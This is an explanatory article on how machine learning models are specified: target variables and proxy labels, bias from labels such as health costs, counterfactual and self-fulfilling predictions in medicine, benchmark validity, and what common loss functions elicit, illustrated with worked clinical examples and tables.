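# Calibration, construct validity and benchmark choice in specifying machine learning models for real-world outcomes

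## From a user's need to a benchmark score

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out a rule from examples, instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The result, called a model, takes in facts about a case, such as a patient's blood results or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. Banks use models to estimate who will repay a loan, weather services use them to forecast rain, and hospitals use them to find patients at risk. The large language models behind chatbots are built the same way, but they learn to predict the next piece of a text.

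Before training starts, someone has to specify the model by choosing what it should predict, which past cases it learns from, how to score its mistakes, and what to do with its output. Someone also chooses the test used to judge the model. Each choice replaces something a user needs with something measurable, and the two rarely match exactly. Even so, people often treat these choices as technical details and settle them quickly.

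### The chain of choices

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a disease. Of these, 200 (2%) have it, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. A follow-up examination would show whether a patient has the disease, but it costs money and causes worry, so the hospital would rather not examine everyone. Its doctors judge a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up. They want a model to help them decide whom to call back.

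The doctors care about the outcome, here whether a patient has the disease. Clinicians and managers usually name the outcome, often loosely, but a model needs a specific column in a database. This column holds the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. For the hospital, it might be a diagnosis code that a doctor entered within a year of the screening. Similarly, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants to know who is creditworthy and predicts the probability of a missed payment.

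Data scientists do much of the work of choosing what a model will predict, and they mostly choose from the data they already have. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The interviewees wanted a target that captured the concept they had in mind, that a model could predict well, that they could explain to colleagues, that would carry over to other sites and that would not cost too much to collect. When these aims conflicted, they tended to compromise on capturing the concept rather than on predictive performance. One required an AUC of 0.7 for a project to go ahead. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Guerdan and colleagues suspect that performance is held to a stricter standard because it comes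 as a single number, while evidence that a target measures the intended concept has to come from several places.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, show how far a target can drift from the original need. They observed a project during six months of fieldwork, while one of them worked on the company's data science team. One of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its project manager asked for better "leads", and the business team decided that a good lead was one that a dealer could finance. The natural target was the dealers' own approval decisions, but few dealers shared them. The team therefore turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market analysis, supported by word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500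 made approval far more likely, so the task became to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

This did not work because too many leads fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the line, and the models separated them at best slightly better than chance. The company halted the project. Passi and Barocas describe a "chain of proxies" in which credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, the dealer's decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. No one person chose the final target, since a project manager, business analysts and data scientists each changed it a little for reasons that made sense at the time. A business analyst later explained the failure in terms of how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, not what makes a lead good.

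The remaining choices are more familiar to engineers. The training data are the past cases from which the model learns, each with its inputs and recorded target. They are often whatever the institution happened to store. The loss function scores each prediction during training, and training adjusts the model to reduce these scores. Engineers choose it, often by accepting their software's default. For a yes-or-no target, the default is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

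The output is what the finished model returns, which can be a label, a quantity or a probability. Engineers usually choose the type of output together with the loss. The hospital's model returns each patient's probability of having the disease. Much will depend on whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

The hospital needs a decision rule to turn a predicted probability into an action. The simplest is a decision threshold, the probability above which the user acts. Data scientists may work this out with clinicians, as in the care programmes that Guerdan and colleagues describe, but the people who bear the consequences of the two errors, or answer for them, should judge how much worse one error is than the other. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the doctors' ratio of 19 to 1 puts the threshold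 at 5%.

### Benchmarks and the Common Task Framework

That leaves the test. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric, usually with a public ranking, on which people compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, split it into four components:

1. a learning problem, which fixes what a model has to predict;
2. a standard dataset, divided into a training set and an evaluation set;
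3. an evaluation metric, the rule that scores a finished model on the evaluation set;
4. a public leaderboard, which ranks the models by score.

In MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, a model must identify which digit from 0 to 9 appears in a small greyscale image of handwriting. The metric is accuracy, the share of images the model gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved.

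The people who build a benchmark choose the problem, the data and the metric, but whether it matters depends on other researchers adopting it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) include that adoption in their definition of a benchmark in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. A team that builds a model for practical use can choose its own metric, which need not be the training loss, but it often borrows an existing one. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built an automatic essay grader with a six-point scale and had adopted the most prominent metric in the literature. The model that did best on that metric never awarded a six, and some students attempted an essay dozens of times to try to get one.

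If the hospital borrows a metric, it risks treating different kinds of error alike. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). They found that most of the frequently used metrics were rather insensitive to the kind of error. Accuracy, for example, gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, though the hospital's doctors do not consider them equivalent.

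Scores on held-out data came to carry so much weight in good part because of money and embarrassment. Liberman, who was close to the events, recounts them in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary for a pioneer of speech recognition. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce published a letter accusing the field of speech recognition of living on glamour and deceit. He wrote that the work "has been an experience, not an experiment," and complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did little and from which nobody learned anything definite.

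Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, where his group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using automatically computed metrics. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and extended this method to compare research groups, giving them all the same data and metric. Liberman thinks the main motive at first was to reassure sceptics that the new money would not be wasted like earlier funding. Many researchers grumbled that the constant testing put them back in kindergarten. But newcomers could now join easily, and steadily falling error rates gave funders a reason to keep paying even when no product was in sight.

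This arrangement is called the Common Task Framework. In a 2017 essay on fifty years of data science, the statistician Donoho says it consists of public training data, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data. He writes that DARPA adopted it for machine translation, with the US standards institute NIST as referee, but Liberman writes that DARPA started with speech and added translation and other problems later. Either way, the framework was in place by the end of the 1980s.

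Around the same time a graduate student, David Aha, set up the UCI repository, which let anyone download datasets already divided into training and test parts. Such splits were already an old practice, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht. It was new, though, for a whole community to reuse the same split to rank its methods. This has led to the current practice, described by Freiesleben and Zezulka, of justifying a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

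Donoho goes further, writing that the winning prediction rule in such a contest has necessarily been tested, and so is "essentially ready for immediate deployment". Whether that follows depends on what a test score estimates.

### What a test score estimates

Call the model *f*. The test set holds *n* cases, each with inputs *x* and a recorded target *y*, and the metric ℓ gives the error for one prediction. The empirical error is the average over the test set:

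$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of wrong answers. An accuracy of 99.87% on MNIST is an empirical error of 0.0013, or 13 misclassified digits in 10,000.

Nobody needs predictions for the test cases, whose answers are already on file. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over all the cases that could come from the same source:

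$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

Here *X* and *Y* stand for the inputs and target of a case drawn at random from the population. No one can compute *R*(*f*) directly, because that would require data on the whole population. The empirical error is an estimate of *R*(*f*), and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the estimate sound.

**The test data are independent of the model.** At a minimum, no test case may appear in the training data, because a model that had only memorised its training cases would then look perfect. Reusing one test set also weakens its independence, because developers see the scores and adjust their models. Language models train on a large part of the public web, so it can be hard to establish that a test question was not in their training data. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, would hold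 generative models to a stricter standard, under which no test example may closely resemble a training example.

**The test data are an i.i.d. sample.** In an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sample, each case comes from the same unchanging distribution, and no case affects the draw of another. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, nobody can test this directly. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that such true distributions do not exist, and that talking as if they did can hide the choices and goals behind a dataset. They prefer to start from finite populations. This seems more useful for the hospital, since someone then has to say which patients the test records are supposed to represent.

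**The test set is large enough.** *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how many test cases are needed to estimate a plain error rate. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/*n*), or 0.01 with 2,500 cases. With 10,000 cases, two standard deviations are at most 0.01, so the estimate is within 0.01 of the true error rate with roughly 95% confidence. A guarantee that does not rely on large-sample approximations takes about 15,000 cases. Halving the uncertainty takes four times the data.

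A test set of 10,000 patients is large enough to estimate the overall error rate well. But the doctors mostly want to know what share of the sick patients the model finds, and only the 200 sick patients can be used to estimate that. If the model finds 160 of them, or 80%, the margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points either way, at two standard deviations.

When the three conditions hold (and sometimes when weaker versions do), the score supports the conclusion that the model will do about as well on new cases from the same population, with the same target and metric, as it did on the test. It also supports a comparison between two models on those terms. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat every further claim as a separate inference with its own conditions. Examples are the claims that the model will do well on other datasets, that it is good at image classification in general, and that someone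 should act on its output. The claim about image classification is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the concept behind it.

Hutchinson and colleagues similarly distinguish between evaluating a learning algorithm and evaluating an application. Someone who wants to know which of two algorithms learns better can learn much from a shared dataset, but a hospital wants to know what will happen when the model is used with its own staff, patients and equipment. Donoho's winning rule is ready for deployment only if the contest happened to use the right target, the right metric and cases from the right population. The three conditions do not cover the choice of target or metric, or whether the contest's population matches the one on which the model will be used.

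Suppose a vendor shows the hospital an excellent score on 10,000 held-out records. The doctors would still have questions. Does the diagnosis code record the disease in everyone who has it, or only in patients who were examined? When the model gives a risk of 20%, do about 20% of those patients turn out to be ill? Would a rival model with a higher AUC also do less harm when a missed case is weighted 19 times as heavily? How many versions did the vendor try on the same records before reporting this one? Will next year's patients resemble the past patients in the records, who may have come from another hospital with different scanners? If staff call back the patients the model flags, will those patients be better off?

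## The prediction target and the outcome users care about

The hospital's model learns from the diagnosis codes of past patients. These recorded targets, called labels, are measurements, though engineers usually treat them as the truth. A code appears only if the patient comes in, a doctor orders the right examination, the examination detects the disease and someone records the result. If any of these steps fails, a sick patient enters the database as a healthy one.

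Suppose the past records cover 10,000 patients from two clinics, each with 5,000 patients and 100 true cases. Clinic A examines people thoroughly and records 90 of its cases. Clinic B is short of staff and records 50. If nobody receives a false diagnosis, the probability that a model can learn from the codes is

$$\Pr(\text{code} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{code} \mid \text{disease}, x) \times \Pr(\text{disease} \mid x)$$

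where *x* stands for what the model knows about the patient, including the clinic. Assume each clinic misses cases at random. A patient whose true risk is 8% then gets a prediction of 7.2% at clinic A and 4% at clinic B. With a threshold of 5%, the hospital calls back the first patient and not the second. A test on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because about 4% of such patients at clinic B really do have a code.

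### When the label is a proxy

Clinic B's codes at least refer to the right disease. Often the database doesn't record the outcome, so developers train on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Outsiders can rarely study the effects of using a proxy in a commercial product, because they cannot see the product's data or objective. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to both for an algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

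The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm computed each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's health in the following year.

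At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Around the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Like the hospital's codes, a count of diagnoses depends on contact with doctors. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, which would, if anything, make the measured gap too small. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

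To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off, replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its target was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare,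 distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

Cost seemed a reasonable target because the programmes existed partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and sicker people usually cost more. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

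| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled from the first model to the last, although each model did best on its own label and acceptably on the others. Someone who looked only at overall performance could have defended choosing any of them.

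The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. With the new label, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was measured in the records and does not show that patients became healthier.

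Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they corrected for the poor score only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised that share to 29.2%.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. A patient's benefit is the difference between their outcome with the programme and their outcome without it, and a database can record only one of these outcomes for each patient.

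### Actual and counterfactual outcomes

Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that doctors often want to predict a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen if all patients received the same care, or if a given patient received no treatment. The labels come from records of what happened under the care each patient actually received. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias, and defines it as a difference between the target as decision makers understand it and the target as the labels represent it. The bias can remain even when every label is correct.

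His main example comes from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was working on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors suggested that this was because they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide admissions would have meant sending people with asthma home.

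Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose asthma doubles the risk of dying under ordinary care, from 10% to 20%, and intensive care lowers it to 5%. Doctors send 900 of the 1,000 patients with asthma to intensive care, and none of the 9,000 patients without asthma.

| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Risk of death under ordinary care | 20% | 10% |
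| Deaths in intensive care | 45 of 900 | none sent |
| Deaths under ordinary care | 20 of 100 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Death rate in the records | 6.5% | 10% |

A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will predict a 6.5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else, which matches the recorded frequencies. But if the hospital gives its beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk, those with asthma will have the lowest priority. Under ordinary care, 200 of them would die instead of 65.

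These records give some evidence of the risk without intensive care, because 20 of the 100 patients with asthma who received ordinary care died. That 20% is a fair estimate only if those 100 patients resembled the other 900. Doctors may well have kept the mildest cases on the ordinary ward, in which case the estimate would be too low. If they had sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records would offer no comparison.

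Tal extends the argument to diagnosis. A doctor deciding whether to order a test wants to know if the patient has the disease, whether or not anyone diagnoses it. In the United States, doctors typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients, so a collection of biopsy results may contain few early cases from them, even if every biopsy is reliable. Clinic B has the same problem. The doctors want to know what clinic B would have found if it had examined its patients as thoroughly as clinic A.

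The actual outcome is sometimes the right target, though, because whether a label is wrong depends on the decision it has to support. A manager planning next winter's beds wants to know how many patients will need a bed under the hospital's usual practice. An insurer setting a budget wants to know actual costs, so the cost model that served Black patients badly might have worked well for that purpose.

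### Predictions that change who gets treated

In the pneumonia example, doctors had chosen the treatments before anyone built a model. Once a hospital uses a model to allocate treatment, its predictions affect the outcomes too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a chance below 10% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Because these patients no longer get ECMO, their survival may worsen, and the hospital will not notice if the technology later improves enough to help them.

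van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can do this kind of harm and still look accurate. Their example is a medical centre that wants to spare some patients with terminal cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, and predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

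Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and that everyone received radiotherapy before the centre adopted the model. Six months later, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group were alive. Radiotherapy did nothing for the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group would have survived. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so the slow group gets radiotherapy and the fast group does not. The slow group still has 60 survivors, but the fast group has 20 instead of 40, so 20 more patients die. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

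Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no patient characteristic that splits patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which only one of the groups meets. The mix of patients stays the same. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC holds steady or rises once it is in use. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, this happens whenever the treatment makes neither group worse off. The model is harmful if using it takes treatment away from a group that benefited or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted on the old data.

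Doctors are more likely to treat the patients at highest risk. If nobody received the treatment before the model was introduced and it works for everyone, treatment guided by a good model will prevent many of the events the model predicts, and its AUC will fall. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

In the same setting, by contrast, a model that is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it cannot have changed any outcomes. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those for whom it changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours but only 20% now survive, so a calibration check would at least detect a problem. But engineers might respond by retraining the model on the new records. It would then predict 20% for these patients,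 and withholding radiotherapy would look even more sensible.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. Models can learn from such patients only while doctors still treat some of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats the loss of information about whether treatment would have worked as the core of the problem, and argues that it occurs even when the prediction did not change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, nobody learns that the treatment would have failed.

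We don't know how often models do this kind of harm in practice. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it can happen without extreme treatment effects, but they used no patient data and left continuous characteristics and mixed past treatment to later work. The practice that worries them does exist in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

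### Labels chosen because they were available

Developers often know that a label falls short and use it anyway. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined ten articles published between January 2023 and June 2024, each describing a tool that used the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions. They worked out from each article what the tool would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal, and compared this with what it did predict. The two differed in three of the ten articles.

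Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists faster and in line with the hospital's official criteria. Too few past decisions had followed those criteria, and relabelling the rest would have taken too long, so they trained their model on decisions that did not always follow them. De Hond and colleagues (2024) hoped to find depression that doctors overlook in cancer patients, but their labels came from diagnoses, so patients whose depression had been overlooked were labelled as not depressed. Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to match patients with lower back pain to the best treatment, but their data showed only which treatment each patient was referred to, not whether it helped.

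All three teams discussed the limitation in their articles. They carried on because they could still achieve other goals, such as saving staff time or testing whether an extra source of data improved predictions. Some of these are good research goals, but according to Kernahan and colleagues, the summaries blurred the difference between them and the original goal. The abstract by Fudickar and colleagues, for instance, still described models that suggest optimal treatments. Ten articles from one area of medical AI are weak evidence of how common the problem is, and the reviewers could judge only what the articles disclosed. Still, the pattern fits the interviews by Guerdan and colleagues, in which data scientists started from the data they had.

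Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want organisations to ask about the target before they decide to build anything. They group the considerations under three headings, which they admit overlap and may not be complete:

- **Validity** is whether the model predicts what its makers think it predicts, both in the training data and in real use.
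- **Value alignment** is whether its goals and behaviour fit the values of the people it affects, such as fairness, privacy and transparency.
- **Reliability** is whether its output stays consistent when the users, the occasion or the conditions change. Feedback loops like the one in the radiotherapy example belong here.

Some researchers regard validity as a prerequisite for values people discuss more often, such as fairness. Courts, for example, use models to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers often train these models on re-arrests. Police arrest people of different races at different rates, even for crimes those groups commit at similar rates. An engineer could therefore equalise a model's errors across races in predicting re-arrests and still leave it unfair in predicting crime.

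### More data and better losses

Collecting more records reduces random error but doesn't change what the label means. For patients at clinic B whose true risk is 8%, the hospital would estimate a risk of 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points at two standard deviations, if it had 1,000 such patients on file. With 100,000, the estimate would still be 4%, with a margin of 0.12 points. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the manufacturer's data covered about 75 times as many people as the hospital's, and the bias was still there.

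A different loss function does not help either, because a loss compares predictions with labels. One loss may lead the model to predict the average label and another the most common one, but neither uses any information about the cases that clinic B missed. An engineer who knew that clinic B records half its cases could double the predictions there, or build the same correction into the loss. But the codes do not contain that figure, so someone would have to examine patients whom the clinic had recorded as healthy.

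### What makes a proxy acceptable

Every target is a proxy to some degree, so calling a label a proxy isn't much of an objection. As Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge, health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. Even a biopsy result depends on where the doctor cut and who looked at the sample. If the hospital waited for a perfect label, it would never build a model, and its doctors would go on choosing patients by habits that might be worse. But the hospital still has to find out how the proxy goes wrong and whether this changes who gets called back.

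Plausibility is weak evidence that a proxy is valid, since health costs were plausible too. Coston and colleagues describe stronger evidence for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, which depends partly on their own decisions. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared its scores with hospital records and found that high-scoring children were also more likely to need emergency or hospital care for an injury. They concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm.

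This is useful evidence because hospitals record injuries separately from the agency's decisions. A second measure with the same flaw would have added little. For instance, comparing clinic B's codes with its prescriptions would miss the patients it never examined. A proxy that tracks the outcome on average can still be biased against a group. Health costs rose with illness, and the cost model's highest-risk group had far more than its share of chronic conditions. The racial gap appeared only when the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. The evidence for a proxy should include such a comparison for each group the decision affects, especially near the threshold. Training a second model on another defensible label takes little extra work and shows how many patients would be treated differently.

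Where past treatment influenced the labels, developers also need to say which treatment a prediction assumes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment, or that estimate how much a treatment would help a given kind of patient. To test whether using a model helps patients, they favour a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model and compare patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access.

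The hospital could start with a smaller study, examining 1,000 randomly chosen patients from each clinic a year after the screening and comparing the findings with the codes already on file. It would expect to find about 20 sick patients at each clinic, with codes for 18 of them at clinic A and 10 at clinic B. With so few cases, the recording rate at clinic B would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, but the study would probably still be large enough to show that the same code means different things at the two clinics.

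## What common loss functions train a model to predict

Even when every label is correct, patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes. The model has to give them all the same prediction, and the loss function determines which prediction scores best. Statisticians say that a loss elicits a quantity, such as the average outcome, if predicting that quantity minimizes the expected loss. Two teams that train the same model on the same records with different loss functions can therefore get predictions that mean different things.

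### Means, medians and probabilities

Suppose an insurer's model must make the same cost prediction for every patient in a group. Next year, 90% of them will cost $1,000 each, and the other 10% will need an operation and cost $31,000 each. The mean cost is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $31,000 = $4,000, while the median is $1,000. The table shows how the mean and the median would each score as the prediction.

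| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (the median) | 90 million | 3,000 |
| $4,000 (the mean) | 81 million | 5,400 |

Predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, because that error equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from the prediction to the mean, and only the distance depends on the prediction. Predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the prediction from $1,000 to $1,001 adds a dollar of error for 90% of the patients and removes a dollar for the other 10%.

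An insurer that budgeted with the median would set aside $1 million for a thousand such patients and receive bills of about $4 million. The $1,000 median may be more useful to a patient who wants to know what a typical year costs. Neither the median nor the $4,000 mean shows that a year's bills could reach $31,000.

For a yes-or-no target, engineers usually record a sick patient as 1 and a healthy one as 0. The mean of these labels is the share of patients who are sick, so squared error elicits a probability. In this setting its usual name is the Brier score. Log loss, which is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no target, elicits the probability too. If a patient's true risk is *p* and the model predicts *q*, the expected log loss is

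$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Its slope is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Absolute error would be a poor choice for the hospital. For patients with a 20% risk, the average error is 0.32 if the model predicts 20% but only 0.20 if it predicts 0, since the median patient is healthy. A model flexible enough to minimise this loss would predict 0 for everyone with a risk below 50%, so the doctors would call back almost nobody.

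A loss is a proper scoring rule if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends judging predicted probabilities by proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and cross-entropy. Predicting the true probability minimizes the loss on average, but not for every patient. If a patient with a 20% risk turns out to be sick, a prediction of 90% has a lower loss than the correct prediction of 20%.

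### The thresholds inside a proper loss

The Brier score and log loss elicit the same probability but differ in how heavily they penalise particular errors. The Schervish representation, named after the statistician Mark Schervish, makes the difference visible. Take a decision threshold *c* and charge *c* for each false alarm and 1 − *c* for each missed case. At the hospital's threshold of 5%, the charges are 0.05 and 0.95, which is the doctors' ratio of 1 to 19. Under mild conditions, every proper loss for a yes-or-no target is a weighted sum of such charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

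$$\ell(y,q) = (1-y)\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc \;+\; y\int_q^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Here *y* is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and *w*(*c*) is the weight on threshold *c*. If a healthy patient gets a prediction of 20%, every threshold up to 20% would produce a false alarm, and the first integral adds up the penalties for these false alarms. If a sick patient gets the same prediction, every threshold above 20% would miss the case, and the second integral adds up the penalties for these misses.

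Proper losses differ in the weight they give each decision threshold *c*. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) gives a constant weight of 2 for the Brier score and a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) for log loss, which is about 21 at a threshold of 5% and 4 at 50%. Suppose a model predicts 1% for a patient whose true risk is 5%, and 46% for one whose true risk is 50%. Both predictions are 4 percentage points too low, and each raises the expected Brier score by 0.0016. The expected log loss rises by 0.041 for the first patient and 0.003 for the second, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

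A model that predicted every patient's true probability would minimize every strictly proper loss, so the choice between these losses would not matter. It matters for real models because they cannot fit every patient exactly. Suppose the hospital measures a blood marker and uses a model that assumes risk is proportional to the marker's level. Among its patients, 1,500 have a level of 1 and a true risk of 6%, while 50 have a level of 10 and a true risk of 40%. The model cannot fit both groups, because the second group's level is ten times as high but its risk is less than seven times as high.

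| | 1,500 patients at level 1 | 50 patients at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 6% | 40% |
| Prediction after training on the Brier score | 4.5% | 45% |
| Prediction after training on log loss | 5.2% | 52% |

With a threshold of 5%, the hospital should call back the larger group, 90 of whom are sick. It would do so if it used the model trained on log loss, but not if it used the one trained on the Brier score. Log loss would be the worse choice if doctors should give a risky treatment only to patients with a risk above 50%, because the model trained on it would wrongly recommend the treatment for the smaller group and the other model would not. A more flexible model that learned a separate risk for each level would predict 6% and 40% under either loss.

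Engineers can also move the weight towards the thresholds that matter, an idea Sharma credits Buja, Stuetzle and Shen with developing in 2005. His paper considers a model used by several groups, each with its own distribution of thresholds, when nobody knows how much each group will use it. He fixes the total weight, because otherwise multiplying the loss by a large number would appear to improve the guarantee, and he requires a minimum weight at every threshold. His method takes the highest of the groups' densities at each threshold, rescales it and raises it to the minimum where it falls short.

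This design minimises a factor that limits how much the worst-served group can lose for a given shortfall in the training loss. In an example with thresholds centred on 20%, 50% and 80%, the factor fell from 1.75 for the Brier score to 1.22, but the predictions improved much less. Sharma trained small models on 1,500 simulated cases, repeated this 20 times, and measured how much more the worst-served group lost than it would have with the true probabilities. The table gives the averages in thousandths.

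| Training loss | Model has the right form | Model has the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.27 | 17.70 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 16.97 |
| Weights averaged over the groups | 0.32 | 16.96 |
| Sharma's design | 0.30 | 16.98 |

When the model had the right form, the differences between losses were small compared with the uncertainty. When it had the wrong form, log loss did about 4% worse than the other losses, which were practically tied. Using the wrong form hurt performance far more than any choice of loss. Sharma does not claim a general advantage for his method, and he tested it only on simulated data with a single type of model. He used ChatGPT and Codex to help with the mathematics, the code and the draft, and he does not claim that the work was independently verified or peer reviewed. His guarantee does not cover a single fixed threshold like the hospital's.

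### Squared error and blurred weather

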